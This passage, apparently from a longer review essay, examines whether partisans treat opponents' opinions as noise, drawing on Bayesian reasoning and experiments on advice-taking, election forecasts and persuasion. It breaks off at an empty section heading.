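# Do people discount the opinions of opposing groups as noise, and does this distort their picture of those groups?

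## What it means to treat an opinion as noise

When someone from an opposing group says what they think, a listener can learn from it, ignore it, or take it as a reason to believe the opposite. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people respond, mostly with American Democrats and Republicans, and philosophers have worked out when each response would be reasonable. Researchers have also studied why people are so often wrong about what their opponents believe. The two questions may be connected, since people who dismiss what the other side says could also fail to learn what it thinks.

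*Partisan biases in social information use* (Molleman, Gradassi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 221 supporters of the two main American parties predicted the vote in 20 states, a week before the 2020 elections. Suppose a Democrat expects the Republicans to win 40% of the vote in some state, then sees that an earlier participant, a Republican, predicted 60%. The Democrat may now make a second guess. Accurate guesses earn money and nobody else sees the answer, so there is little to gain from party loyalty. The Democrat has to judge whether the Republican might know the state well or might be engaging in wishful thinking. There was some basis for suspecting wishful thinking, since Democrats' first predictions were on average 4.2 percentage points more favourable to the Democratic Party than Republicans' were.

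Researchers use "ingroup" for the group a person sees as their own and "outgroup" for a group they see as other or opposed. To the Democrat in this example, another Democrat is a co-partisan and the Republican is a counter-partisan.

### Signal, noise and anti-signal

How strongly a statement counts as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. If the ratio is above 1, the statement is a signal, and the listener should become more confident that it is true. If the ratio is exactly 1, the statement is noise. The speaker was equally likely to make it whether or not it was true, so the listener's confidence should not change. If the ratio is below 1, the statement is an anti-signal, and the listener should become less confident that it is true.

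The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take a listener who is 60% sure that turnout in a state will rise. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A source who is right 70% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, now affirms the claim. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.3, about 2.33, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3.5, which is a probability of about 78%. Other sources, affirming the same claim, leave the same listener elsewhere:

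| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio | Listener's confidence afterwards | The statement is |
|--|--|--|--|
| 70% | 2.33 | 78% | a signal |
| 50% | 1 | 60% | noise |
| 30% | 0.43 | 39% | an anti-signal |

A source who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, provided that the listener knows which is which. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the less accurate source to a measuring instrument whose scale is reversed, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. The instrument's readings are still systematically related to the truth, unlike the results of a coin toss.

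It is therefore hard to be a good anti-signal, someone whose claims are evidence for the opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a buyer might take as evidence that it is worse. The inference works if the dealer knows which car is better and profits from hiding it. A speaker who merely reasons badly doesn't provide such evidence. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, a short text on the forum LessWrong, argues against believing the opposite of what a fool concludes, because there are a million ways to get something wrong and even random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time. A speaker can do reliably worse than that only if their answers are systematically connected to the facts, through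 deceit or through a bias that happens to run against them.

Still, people sometimes take a source's claim as evidence against that claim instead of ignoring it. Collins and colleagues had 99 volunteers rate how convincing they found various claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, on a scale from 0 to 10. The volunteers then learned who had made each claim, which for the valium claim was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. When the source was unreliable, their ratings fell by about 0.7 points, and in a second sample of 79 people they fell by about 1.7 points. An addict has an obvious interest in recommending valium, which may partly explain the drop. The scenarios dealt with matters like cough remedies and nightclubs, so it remains unclear whether a political opponent's party label would have the same effect.

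A listener can lose confidence in a claim by giving its sources less weight, without treating them as an anti-signal, or evidence against what they say. Suppose someone believes a rumour because five acquaintances repeated it, then learns that all five were copying the same party newsletter. Their confidence should drop back towards where it was before they heard the rumour from any of them. Only a drop below that starting point would show that they now treat the acquaintances as an anti-signal.

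The word "noise" also suggests randomness, which is misleading in politics. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) describes a politician who keeps defending the party's policies, including some the listener knows were disastrous. If the party then passes a policy that succeeds, the politician will praise that too, whereas a listener who thought the politician was usually wrong would predict criticism. A fully biased speaker says whatever suits their side whether or not it is true, so their statements have a likelihood ratio of 1 even though they are predictable.

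Most partisans are presumably less extreme than that, and their statements are more informative when they go against their own side. Suppose that a politician repeats the party line 80% of the time, speaks candidly otherwise, and is right in 90% of the candid remarks. The politician will praise a party policy with probability 98% if it worked and 82% if it failed, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of success. The politician will criticise the policy with probability 18% if it failed and 2% if it worked, a ratio of 9 in favour of failure. A listener who began 60% sure that the policy had worked should move to about 64% after the praise and to about 14% after the criticism. In a study by Young and de‐Wit, 145 British participants read dialogues set in an imaginary country and likewise judged that a character should give more weight to a biased source when it spoke against its own side.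 Because the imaginary setting kept the participants' own loyalties out of the experiment, it tested how people reason about bias in general, not how they treat their opponents.

### Measuring how far a listener moves

Experimenters cannot observe the likelihood ratio that a listener has in mind. They can observe how far the listener moves, and the usual measure is the weight on advice:

s = (E2 − E1) / (X − E1)

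Here E1 is the listener's first estimate, X is the other person's estimate and E2 is the listener's second estimate. If a Democrat who expected 40 votes sees a Republican's estimate of 60 and moves to 44, then s = (44 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.2, meaning the Democrat has moved a fifth of the way toward the Republican's estimate. A value of 0 means ignoring the advice, 1 means copying it, and 0.5 means giving the two estimates equal weight. If the Democrat treated the Republican's estimate as an anti-signal and moved down to, say, 37, s would be negative.

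A study's handling of its data determines whether it can detect that last response. Molleman and colleagues, as preregistered, analysed only the answers with s between 0 and 1, which were 88% of the total. Their main results can therefore show differences in degrees of trust, but not how many people moved away from an opponent.

An average can also hide differences between individuals. A mean of 0.2 could come from a group in which everybody moves a fifth of the way toward the advice, or from one in which a fifth of the people copy it and the rest ignore it. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, Molleman, Tump and colleagues (2020) showed 95 Americans pictures of animal groups, asked how many animals there were, and then showed them three other people's estimates. Some participants nearly always compromised and others always kept their first number; a smaller share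 of answers adopted somebody else's estimate. The problem is worse with political opponents, because a mean near zero might hide some people who move toward the other side's opinion and others who move away from it.

People underuse advice even when no opposing group is involved. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, based their account of advice on people's tendency to weight their own estimate above anyone else's, which they called egocentric discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, explain why this usually makes people less accurate. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates tends to be more accurate than either one, so moving halfway toward the advice is a sensible default, but people typically move only about 30% of the way. One explanation is that people know the reasons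 for their own estimate but can't see the reasons for someone else's.

Participants in the animal-counting experiment were able to average. In some rounds they did not see the picture and had only four strangers' estimates to go on, and their answers came close to the plain average of the four. The lopsided weighting appeared when one of the numbers was their own. Missing information about the adviser does not fully explain it either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots alongside artificial advisers, which had no party and no motive to mislead. The participants overweighted their own judgement, even when the experimenters told them how accurate they and the adviser had been.

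A low weight on an opponent's opinion is therefore not, by itself, a sign of partisanship, because some people give little weight to anyone else's opinion. The outgroup discount is the additional weight an opinion loses because it comes from the outgroup. Suppose the Democrat moves 0.2 of the way towards a Republican's opinion and 0.3 of the way towards the opinions of fellow Democrats. The outgroup discount is then 0.1, not the 0.8 that a comparison with full agreement would suggest. If the Democrat also moves only 0.2 of the way towards fellow Democrats, there is no outgroup discount.

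The comparison also has to hold other things equal, such as how far the advice is from the participant's own estimate. People give less weight to distant estimates, whoever made them, and outside the laboratory opponents often do hold distant views. In the election experiment, each participant therefore saw ten predictions from co-partisans and ten from counter-partisans. Apart from a few filler rounds, the advice was always 15 to 18 points from the participant's own guess, and it was good news for their party as often as bad. This design cannot distinguish discounting opponents' advice from giving extra weight to allies' advice. An experiment would need a third adviser with no party label to do that.

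### Evidence about the world and evidence about the speaker

A statement is evidence about its subject, such as turnout, a policy or a cough remedy, and also about the person who makes it. It can be much stronger evidence about one than about the other.

In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Merdes and colleagues set out, a listener learns about a claim and its source at the same time. The listener assumes that the source is either perfectly reliable or, in effect, tossing a coin, but does not know which. Suppose the listener gives a stranger an even chance of being reliable, and the stranger asserts something the listener had thought only 10% likely. The listener's confidence in the claim should rise to 25%, while confidence in the stranger should fall from 50% to about 17%. If the stranger instead says that the Earth is flat, and the listener had put the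 chance of that at one in a million, the chance rises to three in a million. The probability that the stranger is reliable drops from one half to about two in a million, so nearly everything the listener has learned is about the stranger.

Real listeners do something similar, though less dramatically. When Collins and colleagues asked a separate group of 131 people to rate the sources instead of the claims, an expected claim raised a source's rated reliability by about half a point out of ten, and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1 points. The rise appeared again in a second sample, but the data were inconclusive about the fall.

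A listener can learn more about a speaker than whether they are reliable. Asheley Landrum, a science communication researcher, interviewed people who believe that the Earth is flat, and described them in *How Ridiculous Ideas Gain Traction. We're Looking at You, Flat Earth*, a 2019 interview with the Californian broadcaster KQED. Many had come to the idea through YouTube, after watching a series of videos about other conspiracies. Many love science and respect its methods but distrust scientists, whom they see as an elite that mocks honest questions. One asked why a passenger can feel a car moving when nobody can feel the planet move. These details aren't evidence about the shape of the Earth, but they would correct a listener who had assumed that flat-earthers despise science.

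People's explanations of their own beliefs need weighing too. Many of the flat-earthers whom Landrum's team met at a conference said they believed in a flat Earth partly because they read the Bible literally. But in the team's study of openness to flat-Earth videos, the strength of a person's religious belief did not predict openness, while a general readiness to see conspiracies predicted a good deal of it. The flat-earthers' explanations were more informative about how they understood themselves than about what had led them to their belief.

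A listener can thus treat an outgroup's opinions as noise about the world and still use them to form an accurate picture of what its members think, how much their views vary and why they hold them. In practice, though, discounting the opinions as evidence about the world might lead people to discount them as evidence about the group too, in at least two ways. People who expect to learn nothing about the world from their opponents may stop listening, and so miss the evidence about their opponents as well. Or they may doubt that their opponents mean what they say, and so treat even "this is what I believe" as noise.

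### Ignoring, discounting and reversing

Researchers disagree about whether people ignore the other side's opinions, give them less weight than their own side's, or shift their own views in the opposite direction. These accounts predict that the weight on advice from counter-partisans is zero, positive but smaller than the weight on advice from co-partisans, or negative. The disagreement is partly about measurement, since averages can blend all three responses, and partly about causes. A listener may be reacting to the party label itself, to the distance between the two opinions, or to a belief that the other side knows less, and whether the reaction is unreasonable depends on which of these causes it. A separate question is whether any of these responses helps produce the perception gap, the difference between what people think an outgroup believes and what its members report believing.

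## The view that people ignore what the other side says

The most pessimistic view is that people give almost no weight to an opponent's opinion. They avoid asking the other side, and when they hear its answers anyway, they act as if they hadn't. The best evidence comes from experiments on Americans who expected to earn more for accurate answers, which gave them a reason to use any source they thought informative.

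### Whom people ask

For *Partisan Political Beliefs and Social Learning* (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2023), Robbett, Colón and Matthews recruited 1,140 American partisans in spring 2021, about two thirds of them Democrats. Each participant answered five true-or-false questions and earned 25 cents for every correct answer. The questions concerned disputed facts, such as unemployment under the Trump administration and evidence of voter fraud in Georgia in the 2020 election. The researchers chose them because Democrats and Republicans had given very different answers in a pre-test. The figures here come from the study's 2022 working paper.

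Before each question, participants chose to see either how five randomly drawn people had answered it in the pre-test or an answer from a computer that was right 55%, 75% or 95% of the time. They knew how accurate the computer was and which party the five people supported. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one level of computer accuracy and to seeing answers from supporters of their own party, the opposing party or both.

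When participants could instead use a computer that was right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, most of those who could ask co-partisans or a mixed group did so, but fewer than 40% of those who could ask only counter-partisans did. When the computer was right 95% of the time, fewer than 13% of participants asked other people.

This last result suggests that participants mainly wanted the right answer. If they had been consulting co-partisans to learn the party line, a better computer would not have been a substitute. Those who declined to ask counter-partisans therefore probably thought them a poor source of facts, and they were sometimes mistaken. On the Georgia question, for example, a Republican who preferred the weakest computer signal to Democrats' answers chose a nearly useless source over a good one. In the pre-test, 70.5% of Democrats answered that question correctly,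 so a majority of five randomly drawn Democrats would be right about 84% of the time.

People might reasonably distrust their opponents on politics and still trust them on other subjects. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested this with a task unrelated to politics. American participants tried to learn by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps". No rule existed, and they got about half right. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with various political statements. After each answer they saw the response of one of four computer programs presented as other participants. Two programs agreed with them on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%.

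Participants saw each source judge 20 shapes and learned each time whether the source was right. They then judged 120 new shapes. For each, they guessed, chose which of two sources to hear from, saw that source's answer and guessed again. They believed that a bonus depended on their performance. The table gives the results of the first experiment, which 97 people completed, and then the second, which 101 completed.

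| Source | Share of trials on which participants chose it | Average rating of its skill with shapes, out of 100 | How often participants switched when it disagreed |
|--|--|--|--|
| Politically similar, right 80% of the time | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Politically similar, right 50% of the time | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Politically dissimilar, right 80% of the time | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
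| Politically dissimilar, right 50% of the time | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

In both experiments, participants rated a politically similar source that was only guessing as more skilled than a dissimilar source that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, they also asked the similar guesser more often. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. People also copy their own group more in other tasks, as *Copy the In-group* reports, and some will pay to avoid an outgroup source.

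Marks and colleagues let people continue in the shape experiments only if they could say which sources were more similar to them. This excluded 37% of the first group and 46% of the second, leaving the people who had best noticed the political differences. Participants also saw no party labels, so the experiments tested the effect of disagreeing about politics, which differs somewhat from belonging to opposing parties.

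Both studies show that people prefer not to ask the other side, but a choice between two sources shows only which one a person values more, not whether they consider the other worthless. Suppose a Republican thinks five Democrats would get a question right 54% of the time. The Republican should always choose a computer that is right 55% of the time instead. Yet by the Republican's own estimate, the Democrats' answer is a weak signal, and it would deserve a little weight if the Republican heard it without asking.

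### What people do with the answers

Robbett and colleagues also measured how people responded to the answers they had asked for. Each additional co-partisan who gave the answer that suited the participant's party made the participant about 10 percentage points more likely to give it too. Mixed groups had a similar effect. When most of the five co-partisans gave an answer that was wrong and awkward for their own party, participants still agreed with them two thirds of the time.

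Participants had chosen to look at what counter-partisans said, but their own answers barely changed with it. The response was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) and was clearly weaker than the response to co-partisans (p = 0.004). Something similar may hold for opinions about which issues matter. *Social norms explain prioritization of climate policy* reports that the priority Americans give to climate policy depends more on what their own party thinks than on a reaction against the other party, and that Republicans are "not highly sensitive to what Democrats think".

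A p-value of 0.12 is weak evidence of an effect, but it is not evidence that the effect is zero. If opponents' answers made no difference, chance alone would produce a response at least this large about 12% of the time. A 95% confidence interval would include zero, but also a response more than twice as large as the one measured. The estimate is imprecise partly because so few people asked their opponents anything. The comparison with co-partisans provides stronger evidence, and it shows that people discount opponents' answers but not that they ignore them entirely. Some people could also have moved in opposite directions, which would partly cancel out in the average.

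Another difficulty is that participants chose whether to look, so chance determined which five answers they saw but not who saw them. People who ask their opponents presumably trust them more than most partisans do, which would make their lack of response even more striking. Robbett and colleagues found some support for this in control groups, whose members saw other people's answers without asking for them and went along with the majority almost 10 percentage points less often than participants who had asked. But some people may consult opponents out of curiosity about what the other side thinks, and they would have no reason to change their own answer.

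People in the control groups also agreed with the other party's majority less often than with their own party's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose questions that divide the parties. Participants would have matched their own side more often even if nobody had seen anyone else's answers.

The shape experiments fit less well with the idea that people ignore their opponents. When participants disagreed with the skilled but politically dissimilar source, they switched to its answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 52% in the second. For the equally skilled but politically similar source, the figures were 62% and 58%. Political difference therefore reduced a skilled source's influence by only four to six percentage points. In Marks and colleagues' statistical model, participants' mistaken ratings of skill accounted for the whole effect of politics on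 influence.

Somebody who guessed again at random would switch half the time, so these switching rates do not prove influence on their own. But participants switched only 42% and 41% of the time when the politically dissimilar source was guessing. If they had been ignoring both dissimilar sources, they would have switched no more often in response to the skilled one.

Here too, participants chose their advisers rather than being assigned them at random. The comparison of switching rates includes only the people who had heard from all four sources at least once, 70 of the 97 in the first experiment and 75 of the 101 in the second. It leaves out anyone who never asked one of the dissimilar sources, and these may be the people most inclined to ignore such sources. Participants may also have turned to a dissimilar source mainly when they were unsure of their own answer, which would have made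 them more willing to switch. Marks and colleagues suggested testing whether the results hold when people receive information passively.

There is also evidence that people can come to use the other side's information even if they start out wary of it. *Facts Over Partisanship* describes an experiment in which participants at first relied more on ingroup sources than on outgroup ones, especially if they strongly disliked the other side. As they learned which sources were reliable, this bias shrank or even reversed. If participants had a fixed habit of ignoring opponents, the bias would not have changed with experience.

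### Answers that people did not ask for

If everybody sees other people's answers, the results no longer depend on who chooses to look. In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) used this design with 2,400 Americans, half self-described conservatives and half liberals. Participants saw a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice, forecast its extent in 2025, and were paid more for more accurate forecasts. The graph is easy to misread because it ends with an upturn, which some people expect to continue. Akpan (2018) explains in *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* that the ice had been shrinking for decades, but the last year on the graph, 2013, came just after the lowest year on record.

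Participants made a forecast and then had two chances to revise it. Those in the control groups revised alone. The rest were in networks of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, where each person saw the average forecast of four others. Some networks showed no political information, while others showed either the two parties' logos below the average or the political ideology of each of the four people.

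At first, about 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals correctly forecast a decline. In the networks without political cues, these figures rose to 88% and 86% by the end, according to Sloane's University of Pennsylvania article *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* Conservatives seem to have benefited particularly from the liberals' answers, because in conservative-only networks the final figure was just 71%. There were only five such networks, but the result suggests that people learn from the other side when they can't tell whose answers they are seeing.

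The political cues produced the study's best-known result. Centola told Sloane that the improvements "vanished completely" when party logos appeared on the screen, and Akpan called social learning "nonexistent" in networks where people could see each other's politics. If a small picture of an elephant and a donkey can have this effect, people seem to ignore the other side's answers as soon as they are thinking about parties.

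Guilbeault and colleagues did find less learning with political cues when they counted how many people forecast a decline. But when they measured how far each forecast was from NASA's projection, conservatives improved by about the same amount with or without political cues. Their average error fell by 0.57 million square kilometres without cues, by 0.57 million when they saw their neighbours' ideologies and by 0.56 million when they saw the logos, compared with 0.33 million in the control groups. The difference from the control groups was statistically significant only for the networks without cues. Liberals who could see their neighbours' ideologies improved significantly more than liberals who worked alone.

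The researchers also ran the three kinds of network at different times during a year, each with its own control groups. They therefore did not randomly assign participants to networks with or without political cues, and the networks might have differed in other ways as well.

Above all, participants saw a single average that usually mixed conservative and liberal forecasts, so they could not accept their allies' forecasts and leave out their opponents'. A participant who paid less attention to the average when the logos were on screen gave less weight to both sides.

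A follow-up experiment with 677 people came closer to testing how they treat opponents. Each participant saw four separate forecasts, supposedly from other participants, two pointing upward and two downward. For some participants, labels attributed the upward forecasts to conservatives and the downward ones to liberals. Without the labels, significantly more conservatives corrected their forecasts than made them worse (p = 0.02). With the labels, conservatives did not improve significantly (p = 0.21). Liberals improved in both cases.

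This is what one would expect if conservatives ignored forecasts that they knew came from liberals. However, they could also see from the labels that the two upward forecasts came from fellow conservatives, so they may have been giving extra weight to their own side. Also, one result can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other, and Guilbeault and colleagues reported no direct test of the difference.

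### Why several opponents may count as one

People might also give little weight to the number of opponents who agree, because they suspect them of copying one another. Suppose that five people, each right 60% of the time, agree on a claim that a listener thinks is as likely to be true as false. If the five reached their views independently, the listener's confidence in the claim should rise from 50% to about 88%. If four of them copied the fifth, it should rise only to 60%.

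The psychologist David Wilder argued that people draw this kind of distinction when they see others as members of a group. In *Homogeneity of Jurors* (1978), he had 144 American students listen to a recording of eight jurors discussing a child burned when a vaporizer set fire to his blanket. The jurors all blamed the mother, each for a different reason. Every student heard the same recording, but some were told that all eight jurors had the same race and type of job, such as white manual workers. Others were told that the jurors came from two such groups, or from four.

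The same arguments were more persuasive when they seemed to come from more groups. On a scale from 1 to 12, students rated the mother's responsibility at 7.1 to 7.6 when the jurors belonged to one group, and at 9.75 when they belonged to four. They also thought the jurors in the four-group version had been far more independent of one another. However, the descriptions did not affect how much students blamed the manufacturer. In earlier experiments, Wilder found that six speakers had the most influence when he presented them as three pairs and the least when he presented them as a single group.

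Other researchers have found the same tendency, but it is not universal. In an experiment described in *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019), three students who had thought about an issue separately were more persuasive than a committee of three, which was no more persuasive than a single student. After reviewing many such experiments, Mercier and Morin conclude that people often notice when opinions have an obvious common cause, such as a boss who ordered everyone to agree, but usually don't when the only clue is that the same advisers tend to agree with each other. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* found that most participants were about equally persuaded whether the people who agreed on a claim cited the same source or different ones. Only a minority gave clearly more weight to independent sources.

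Wilder's jury experiment varied how many groups the jurors came from, but did not test whether students treated an outgroup differently from their own group. For his explanation to apply to political opponents, people would have to see opponents as especially alike. Some evidence suggests that people see outgroups this way, at least when outgroup members behave badly. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* found that participants who saw one outgroup member act competitively tended to expect the same of the others, but did not generalise this way from cooperative behaviour. With their own group, they generalised equally from both. However, the study was about behaviour, and people may judge opinions differently.

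If partisans treat their opponents as a single voice, five opponents who agree would move them about as much as one would. In an experiment like that of Robbett and colleagues, so small a response could easily fail to reach statistical significance. But suspecting opponents of copying each other is only a reason to learn little from the fifth, not to ignore the first. To ignore them all, a partisan would also have to regard their shared view as noise.

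## The view that people give the other side less weight, but some

Several experiments suggest that partisans do use what the other side tells them, though somewhat less than what their own side tells them. How much less seems to depend on whether they hear a factual estimate, an argument, or only that a party supports a policy.

### A small discount on factual estimates

In the experiment on the 2020 election, participants moved on average 29% of the way towards the prediction they saw, a weight of 0.29. Molleman and colleagues estimated that participants gave a prediction 0.03 less weight when it came from someone in the other party rather than their own (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.05). The predictions were usually about 16 points from the participant's own, so a typical participant moved between four and five points, and the other person's party changed this by about half a point.

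If moving halfway toward another person's prediction is a sensible default, participants fell short of it by about 0.21. This egocentric discounting, or favoring one's own prediction, was seven times the outgroup discount. Confidence also mattered more than party, since participants gave other people's predictions 0.05 more weight when they were unsure of their own.

The discount appeared mainly among Republicans, who gave fellow Republicans 0.033 more weight than they gave Democrats. Democrats favoured their own side by only 0.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Molleman and colleagues attribute the effect to Republicans, but they had not planned this comparison, and the difference between 0.033 and 0.009 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

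The contrast was sharper for bad news. When a prediction was worse for the Republican Party than they had predicted themselves, Republicans gave it 0.053 less weight if it came from a Democrat. Democrats gave bad news about their own party 0.011 less weight if it came from a Republican. When the news was good, the source's party changed the weight Republicans gave it by only about 0.01. Republicans may have found a Democrat's prediction of Republican success more credible because it went against the Democrat's own side, or they may have welcomed good news from anyone.

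### What the average hides

The low average in the election experiment reflects both refusals to move and compromises that favoured the participant's own guess. Participants kept their first prediction in 24% of rounds, copied the other person's in 4% and chose something in between in 58%. Given the overall mean of 29%, the compromises must have averaged a little over a third of the way to the other person's prediction.

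In the remaining rounds, participants moved away from the other person's prediction or overshot it. The main analysis left these answers out, which would be a problem if participants had moved away mostly from counter-partisans. But they were not significantly more likely to move away from a counter-partisan's prediction than from a co-partisan's.

These percentages are of rounds, not people, but individuals were fairly consistent. Those who moved a long way towards co-partisans' predictions also tended to move a long way towards counter-partisans', so someone who ignored an opponent was quite likely to ignore most people.

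The average outgroup discount is small, but it could be misleading in the same way, since a minority may still ignore the other side. A difference of 0.03 might mean that everybody gives opponents slightly less weight. It would also arise if nine people in ten moved 30% of the way towards anyone's prediction, while the tenth moved that far towards co-partisans' predictions and ignored counter-partisans completely. Participants did differ in how much they favoured their own side, and strong partisans favoured it slightly more. But each person's average for each party rested on at most eight rounds, so some of these differences are presumably due to chance.

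### Surprising statements

If people discount opponents because they expect them to say whatever suits their side, the discount should shrink when opponents say something that doesn't. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, tested this four days before the 2024 presidential election. Across two studies, 528 Americans estimated the probability that Donald Trump would win, read an expert's prediction and then estimated it again. They earned more for accurate answers.

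The first study used a report that the polling analyst Nate Silver said his gut told him Trump would win. The second used a report that the forecaster Allan Lichtman predicted a victory for Kamala Harris. The researchers randomly attributed each report to the *New York Times*, which Republicans tend to distrust, or Fox News, which Democrats tend to distrust. They measured the change in each participant's log odds of a Trump victory, which equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the participant implicitly gave the report. The table converts the average changes into the probability of a Trump victory for someone who started at 50%.

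| Prediction and outlet | Democrats | Republicans |
|--|--|--|
| Trump will win, *New York Times* | 52% | 54% |
| Trump will win, Fox News | 50% | 53% |
| Harris will win, *New York Times* | 45% | 44% |
| Harris will win, Fox News | 40% | 48% |

Beliefs changed most among Democrats who read on Fox News that Harris would win. Republicans responded more to the prediction of a Trump victory when it came from the *New York Times*. Bronnikov and colleagues conclude that surprising reports changed beliefs more than congenial sources did.

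The evidence for this is weak, because neither party's response differed significantly between the two outlets in either study. A prediction of a Harris victory should also surprise Republicans more on Fox News than in the *New York Times*, but they moved further when they read it in the *New York Times*. Both outlets were reporting a named expert's forecast, so readers who distrusted an outlet could still believe that the expert had made it.

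The results fit less well with the idea that partisans ignore sources from the other side. Republicans became significantly less confident of a Trump victory after reading Lichtman's prediction in the *New York Times*, even though the news was unwelcome and came from a paper many of them regard as hostile.

### Unwelcome facts from a neutral source

Opponents often say unwelcome things, so people who seem to be discounting the speaker may instead be resisting the message. One way to separate the two is to have a neutral source deliver the message. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, asked 990 Americans how likely certain statements were to be true. One was that median household income, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, under President Obama. A computer then told participants four times whether the statement was true or false, and they knew each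 message had a 75% chance of being right. Reporting their true beliefs gave them the best chance of winning a bonus.

Because the computer's messages were right 75% of the time, each had a likelihood ratio of 3, and Hill could calculate how much each participant's belief should have changed. On average, participants changed their log odds by 73% as much as Bayes' rule required. They changed them by about the right amount when a message supported their initial belief, but by only 59% as much as they should have when it contradicted that belief. For example, someone who is 60% sure that a statement is true should drop to 33% after a message that it is false. Making 59% of that adjustment would leave them at about 44%.

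Even so, Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the truth on all six political statements. The statement about household income was true and awkward for Democrats, yet their average confidence in it rose from 50% to 70%, while Republicans' rose from 63% to 74%. Another true statement, that the federal debt had more than doubled under Ronald Reagan, was awkward for Republicans, yet their confidence in it rose by 11 percentage points, compared with less than three for Democrats. Partisans were no more biased than independents who started with similar beliefs.

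Some participants were much less responsive than average. In 24% of cases, a participant's answer about a political statement stayed the same through all four messages. But only about 6% of participants never changed their answer to any of their three statements, two of which were political and one about their score on a quiz.

Hill's figures show that people underuse unwelcome information even when it comes from a computer of known accuracy rather than from an opponent they might distrust. The figures therefore do not measure how much weight people give to opponents, but they do mean that some of the resistance partisans show to each other outside the laboratory may have little to do with who is speaking.

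### Arguments from the other side

A listener who hears only an estimate has to decide how far to trust its source, but one who hears an argument can also judge the reasons separately from the source. Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that such information moves almost everyone's views in the same direction, at least slightly, and moves supporters of both parties by roughly similar amounts.

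Coppock's 2019 draft of the book describes an experiment with an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator who wanted to replace the tax code with a 14.5% flat tax. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby showed the article to randomly chosen participants, first among about 1,000 Americans recruited online and then among policy professionals such as congressional staff and journalists. They asked all participants how strongly they favoured a flat tax, on a scale from 1 to 7. In both samples, the article raised support by half a point to one point among Democrats, and by a similar amount among Republicans.

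Democrats moved towards the opinion of a Republican politician, even though the article offered little strong evidence. This does not show whether they discounted the politician's opinion, because nobody read the same article under a Democrat's name. The two parties' responses are also hard to compare, since Republicans already favoured a flat tax more and their support had less room to rise.

In the experiments Coppock reviews, reading an article or watching an advertisement typically moves opinions by about five percentage points. Between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. If both parties move equally in the same direction, the distance between them stays the same, so continuing disagreement is not evidence that neither side is listening.

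People may also learn from someone who makes them angry. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving dinner for a wall on the Mexican border. Afterwards the progressive likes the uncle far less and is slightly more opposed to the wall, but is a little more willing to spend money on other kinds of border security. Anyone who asked only how the progressive felt about the uncle would think the argument had failed completely. The example shows why disliking a speaker is a poor measure of how much weight someone gives to what the speaker says.

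Partisans can even accept arguments that their own leaders oppose. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. The messages were no less persuasive when participants knew that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

In most of these experiments, people read only the arguments, in calm conditions, but political arguments often come with insults or reach people who are already angry. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, tested whether this matters, using the Affordable Care Act, the health law Obama signed in 2010. In the first experiment, 1,514 Americans read either an unrelated text or an article claiming that the law was speeding up or slowing down the growth of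 health costs. Supporters of both parties shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. Stronger evidence had larger effects, but partisans did not dismiss weak evidence more readily when it favoured the other side.

A second experiment, with 4,506 participants, varied the level of hostility. Before reading about the law, some partisans wrote about why they preferred their own party and disliked the other one, while the rest wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own. The articles were either civil or insulting. One insulting article called Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

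Some participants criticised their own party and then read a civil article. Unwelcome evidence changed their attitude to the law by 6 percentage points, and welcome evidence changed it by 4. When the writing task, the article or both were hostile, unwelcome evidence moved participants by only 3 points and welcome evidence by 7. In those cases, the evidence pushed Democrats and Republicans about 5 points further apart, although both had received the same information.

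Hostility halved the average effect of unwelcome evidence, though some groups stopped responding to it. A civil article in favour of the law did not move Republicans who had just written about disliking Democrats, but it moved Republicans 6 points if they had first criticised their own party.

People in the calmest condition had just listed their own party's faults, which may have made them unusually open to the other side. But participants in the first experiment also accepted unwelcome evidence, without doing that exercise. Insults may also lead people to discount an article partly by revealing which side wrote it. A Republican who reads that Republicans are idiotic can guess that the writer is an opponent. This would not explain why the hostile writing task reduced the effect of civil articles.

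### Party positions

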